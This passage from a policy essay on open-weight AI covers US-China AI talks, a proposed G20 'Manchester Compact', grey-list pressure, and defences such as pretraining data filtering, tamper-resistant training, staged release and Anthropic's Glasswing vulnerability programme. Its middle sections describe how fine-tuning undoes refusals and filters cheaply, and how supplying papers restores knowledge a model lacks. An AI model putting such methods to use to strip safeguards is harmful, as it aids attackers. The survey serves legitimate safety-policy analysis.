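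- On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention such an agreement.

The military understanding resembles one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement, but sees value in talks without negotiations. Each side would explain how it identifies and reduces a particular risk, and would contact the other between regular meetings if something urgent happened. Such talks could help Chinese officials choose a better test than counting parameters, and neither side would have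 to trust the other's promises.

The warning channel could also help after an attack. Suppose someone uses a DeepSeek model to break into American banks, as an attacker did to South Korean ones. American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts whether the state was involved, and China could tell DeepSeek to close the attacker's account. Closing the account would work only if the attacker was using DeepSeek's own servers. If the attacker had downloaded the model, the channel might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the governments, but it couldn't stop the attack.

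### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting, independent safety checks and beneficial use among its aims. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Burnham acted after AISI's leaders warned in a letter that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend.

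The G20 is a sensible place to look for such an agreement, because its members include the home countries of most of the insulated developers: China, the United States, France, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates, home of TII and G42, is not a member.

For open-weight models, independent checks are the most important part, provided they happen before publication. Human intervention and incident reporting would do little about copies the developer can't see or stop. If the Compact required an independent test before any developer published a highly capable model, and each government enforced this at home, it would close the gap that foreign regulators can't. A requirement only to keep humans in control of the models that developers operate would fit OpenAI and Anthropic much better than Z.ai.

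The politics look difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Britain has also chosen to seek international agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore be asking other governments to accept principles it has not yet made binding at home.

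### Could a grey list work for AI?

Governments have found a way to put pressure on each other over money laundering without a court or an army. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards for preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It can't fine a country, but it can make banks wary of one:

1. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and how well it enforces them.
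2. If they find serious gaps, the country agrees to a plan for closing them, and the FATF puts it on a public "grey list".
3. Banks elsewhere check the country's customers and payments more closely, because their own regulators can punish them for handling criminal money. Some charge more or withdraw.
4. The country closes the gaps to get off the list.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that capital inflows to emerging and developing countries fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF listed them. For an economy of $400 billion, that would be about $30 billion. Countries are often listed when investors have other reasons to be nervous, and the effect of those reasons is hard to separate from the effect of the listing, but even half that sum would matter to a finance minister.

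A similar list for AI could name countries that let developers publish dangerous models without testing them. Investors, chip suppliers and cloud companies would treat developers in those countries with more suspicion. The resulting losses would lead the government to tighten its rules, which would restrain even a developer with no customers to lose.

The grey list works because money has to pass through banks, which are regulated. A model that anyone can copy needs no such intermediary, and a single careless host can supply it to the whole world, whereas a careless bank lets through only the payments it handles.

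A country on the financial list also loses money it wanted to receive, whereas foreigners who stop downloading a free model mostly deprive themselves. Reforming to get off the list also prevents more harm in finance, because a country that reforms its banks can stop most future criminal payments, while one that reforms its AI rules can't recall the weights its developers have already published.

China would be an especially hard country to list. Its developers can raise money at home, as DeepSeek did, and its economy is too important for most banks to avoid. The FATF decides by consensus, and China is a member. An AI list that followed the same procedure could not include China or the United States without that country's own consent.

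A list might have more effect on the United Arab Emirates, which was on the FATF's grey list from 2022 to 2024. The UAE wants American chips for its data centres and foreign investors for MGX, and being listed could threaten its access to both. Listing is therefore better suited to state-backed developers in smaller countries than to the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open weights.

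### Should anyone expect rival states to show restraint?

Self-interest could be enough to make governments restrain their own developers, because a dangerous model that anyone can download threatens the country that produced it as well as its rivals. The United States and China have both shown that they will interfere with their leading developers when they think national security requires it, and neither needed a treaty to do so.

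The strength of this reason depends partly on what the other state does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state gains 10 points of influence when its developers publish a very capable model. Once the first such model is in circulation, every state loses 15 points through attacks, whoever published it. A second model adds only 2 points to that loss, because attackers already have something similar. The table shows the result for one state.

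| | Rival holds back | Rival allows publication |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 0 | −15 |
| **This state allows publication** | −5 | −7 |

Each state does best by copying the other. Holding back is the better choice if the rival also holds back, but it only gives up the influence if the rival allows publication. An agreement between them could therefore last without enforcement, since neither would gain by breaking it, though they would still have to believe each other. A third country could also ruin the arrangement by letting its own developer publish, because both states would then be in the right-hand column. That is a good reason to want an agreement as broad as the Manchester Compact.

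The result changes if influence is worth more, say 20 points. A state that publishes then gains 5 points when its rival holds back and 3 when both publish. Both outcomes are better than 0, so the two states would have no reason to agree to hold back. Officials who see AI mainly as a contest for world leadership probably think they are in this position, and Trump's opposition to global rules and China's promotion of open-source models suggest that many officials see AI this way.

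A promise not to publish model weights is much easier to verify than a promise about what happens inside a closed laboratory. If China promised to keep its most capable weights private and Moonshot published them anyway, the world would know within hours. That would be too late to prevent the harm, but a government that expects to make further agreements has a reason to avoid such an obvious breach.

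That makes restraint more likely for some risks than for others. A government that forbids the publication of a model can still use it for its own defence, espionage and research, so it gives up influence but no military ability. To reduce the risk of losing control of a model, it might have to stop its own laboratories from training one, and it would have to trust its rival to do the same unobserved. Neither government has offered to do this. Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows would still apply.

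Both governments could also lose interest in restraining developers. The United States lifted its order against Anthropic, and China's ministries may soften their draft after hearing from the companies it affects. Even if the final rules are strict, they would apply only to future releases, because the draft exempts technology that is already public, including GLM-5.3.

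## What protection is left when no one can restrain the developer?

Suppose Z.ai builds a model more dangerous than GLM-5.3, its customers don't object, and no government stops it from publishing the weights. Two things could still limit the harm without anyone penalising Z.ai. Z.ai may have its own reasons to train the model to be harder to misuse, and the organisations that attackers would target may have prepared.

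### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually still contains the information needed to answer it, so an attacker only has to train away the refusal. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that information out of the model. A program scores each document for dangerous content, such as detailed work on pathogens, and the developer discards the highest-scoring documents before training starts. An attacker then has to add the missing information through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of documents.

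*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one filtering method took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has worked best for removing a whole scientific field, and badly for very narrow topics and general habits such as going along with harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

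Undoing that filter in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. This is far more than it takes to undo ordinary safety training, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins as language models do in text. They trained models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models made 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% of it for viral ones. The filter therefore weakened them roughly where it was meant to, though most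 of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for about $80 in the case of the largest model.

These prices assume that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to use it, and an amateur may have neither. But someone can also give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. Filtering therefore hinders a novice more than it hinders an expert who already knows which papers to supply.

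### Making the protection harder to undo

Other methods change how the model learns. A developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model to make the attack less effective, or can try to erase particular knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best have held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

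Starting earlier may help. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge:

1. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text.
2. They trained the model normally on the rest, which adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the text better.
3. After every 50 steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model became worse at predicting medical text.
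4. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers and counted how much text it needed to catch up with an unfiltered model.

The suppressed model needed three times as much text as a model with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at about 1 billion. Its general abilities declined little, although its ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined more.

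Even a twentyfold advantage is small in absolute terms, since the largest model caught up after about 2.1 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the text in its original training. That model was also far smaller than the leading open-weight models. If the advantage keeps growing with model size, suppression could become a serious obstacle for attackers, but nobody has tried it on a frontier model.

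Such results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. Some developers have begun to use these methods in models they release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it remains uncertain how well the methods work against real attackers.

### Releasing a model in stages

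A developer can also delay losing control of a model through a staged release. It first lets a small group use the model on its own servers, then admits more users, and publishes the weights last. At each stage it can watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards, or decide to go no further. Z.ai did a short version of this when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

OpenAI used a delay in 2025 to test its open-weight model gpt-oss in the form an attacker might create. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how the company trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published gpt-oss. OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar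 ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

A developer could also release only part of a model. It could publish most of the layers and keep the rest on its servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without its help. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every word, and Casper and colleagues warn that users may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. Maiwald and colleagues mention methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a few parameters during training. The developer could then give verified researchers the full model and publish a copy without those parameters.

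Staging a release postpones misuse of the full weights but doesn't prevent it, unless the developer decides to stop before the last stage.

### Why would an insulated developer bother?

Few open-weight developers say much about such methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in a few sentences. Only OpenAI's report described testing a model after tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these methods. Developers may do more than they report, but the omissions are not encouraging.

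One reason to expect more is that filtering costs little. In the earlier invented example, a small developer with a generous backer gained only $120,000 a year from a safeguard. If that developer spends $10 million on training, filtering would cost under 1% of that, or less than $100,000. It would be worth buying if it cut the risk as much as the original $5 million safeguard. Filtering also needs no staff to monitor users afterwards, and most customers would never notice that a model contained little information about pathogens.

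A developer that wants to keep publishing weights has another reason to guard against misuse. Özcan and colleagues argue that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models. A ban that followed would hurt DeepSeek or Z.ai even if no customer left over the incident itself. But each developer bears the full burden of its own precautions, and a rival's carelessness could still bring on a ban. This weakens the motive unless open-weight developers agree on a common standard. Founders and staff may also not want to help someone make a weapon.

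The research is harder to finance. Casper and colleagues say that private incentives for it are limited and that its results are a collective good, which everyone can use whether or not they paid. A company that invents a better filter can't easily charge rivals for it, and gets little credit if attackers eventually find a way round it. Governments and charitable foundations are the natural funders, and staff of Britain's AISI helped write both the review and the protein study. Public money would go further here than in most safety work, because a published method costs nothing to copy and a Chinese laboratory can adopt it without anyone's agreement. State funds that already pay for models or computing could also require recipients to use such methods.

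### Using the months before an open model catches up

If a closed developer reaches a dangerous ability first and shares it with defenders, they can look for weaknesses before attackers can download a model with the same ability. AISI calls the lag between closed and downloadable models preparation time. It estimates the lag at four to seven months for hacking skills and warns against applying that estimate to other abilities.

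Anthropic tried to use this time through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

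Progress in open-source code was slower, because volunteers maintain much of it. By 22 May, the count of flaws rated high or critical in severity looked like this:

| Stage | Number of serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
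| Patched | 75 |

These were early results, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Six months later, the public counts still showed a large backlog. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 findings of all severities. But the ledger lags. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that it listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about one in eight.

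Even that figure leaves out much of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the fixes appearing in Anthropic's ledger. The wider figures show signs of such work. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

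VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and it doubts that the rest were very dangerous. That may be right, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time.

### How much exposure is left?

The basic sum is simple:

months of exposure = months needed for repairs − capability lag

If repairs take 12 months and an open-weight model matches the closed one after 10 months, 2 months of exposure remain. Halving that lag to 5 months more than triples the exposure, to 7 months.

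The harm may grow faster than that, because more flaws are still open when the downloadable model is released. Suppose there are 1,200 flaws and defenders repair them at a steady rate. One flaw that stays open for a month after the release counts as one flaw-month.

| Repairs take | Lag | Flaws still open at release | Months of exposure | Flaw-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months | 200 | 2 | 200 |
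| 12 months | 5 months | 700 | 7 | 2,450 |
| 12 months | 7 months | 500 | 5 | 1,250 |
| 6 months | 5 months | 200 | 1 | 100 |

With the shorter lag, attackers get about 12 times as many flaw-months. A staged release that adds two months to a five-month lag roughly halves the total. Even two extra weeks would cut it by about 14% if defenders kept working at the same pace. Repairing everything in six months would help much more and doesn't require the developer's co-operation.

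Repairs are less orderly than this in practice. The time defenders have to fix flaws starts when they get access to the closed model, which may be after its developer does. Each new model also finds flaws that the last one missed, so the list of flaws to fix keeps growing. And a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was before users have installed it, as GLM-5.3 demonstrated with Firefox.

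Anthropic is trying to shorten the repair time. From January 2027, it will normally give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw no longer stays secret for three months. Anthropic accepts that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, can't always be fixed that fast. A power company that can update its control systems only during a yearly shutdown faces a long wait whether the lag is five months or ten.

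### Why biology is different

A software flaw is a specific mistake, so once a programmer fixes it and users install the fix, an attacker can't use it again. Copying the fix to a million computers costs almost nothing, and the model that found the flaw can often help write it.

Biology has no comparable list of flaws to work through. A vaccine protects against particular pathogens, and an attacker could choose a different one. People also have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to everyone at risk. Broader defences exist, and Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can refuse to make dangerous sequences. But suppliers in many countries have to co-operate for screening to work, and an attacker might need only one careless supplier.

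If such preparations took five years, a 10-month lag would leave 50 months of exposure and a 5-month lag would leave 55, so halving the lag would make little difference. Keeping the knowledge out of the model is worth more in biology, which is also where filtering has worked best. Filtering is least promising for hacking, but defenders there can do a great deal in a few months.

### Who pays for preparation?

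An obvious objection to preparation is that it lets the developer avoid responsibility. Z.ai publishes a model for free, and hospitals, banks and unpaid programmers have to protect themselves from it. Some of that work is wasted, because programmers have to read reports that turn out not to describe security flaws. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans whose findings its staff haven't checked. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports as not being security flaws and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess.

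The objection is right about fairness, but refusing to prepare wouldn't shift the cost to Z.ai. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, goes further. It argues that governments should concentrate on better cybersecurity because they can't keep dangerous models from criminals. That gives up too early on models nobody has published yet, since keeping them from criminals for even a few months gives defenders time. Preparation does help against every attacker, though, including one who uses a stolen closed model or no AI at all.

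If a government always prevents the damage, a developer has less reason to fear that its next release will cause a scandal, which can also make it more careless. This effect matters less for a developer that had little to fear in the first place, but it could weaken the pressure on others.

Governments can at least keep the cost of repairs from falling on volunteers. If each of the 5,087 flaws in Anthropic's November total took 20 hours to check and fix, at $100 an hour (both invented figures), the total cost would be about $10 million. Software companies that build on open-source code could pay part of that, and so could closed developers, whose models also make repairs necessary. Installing the fixes in every hospital and power station would cost far more, and patients, customers and taxpayers would end up paying most of it.
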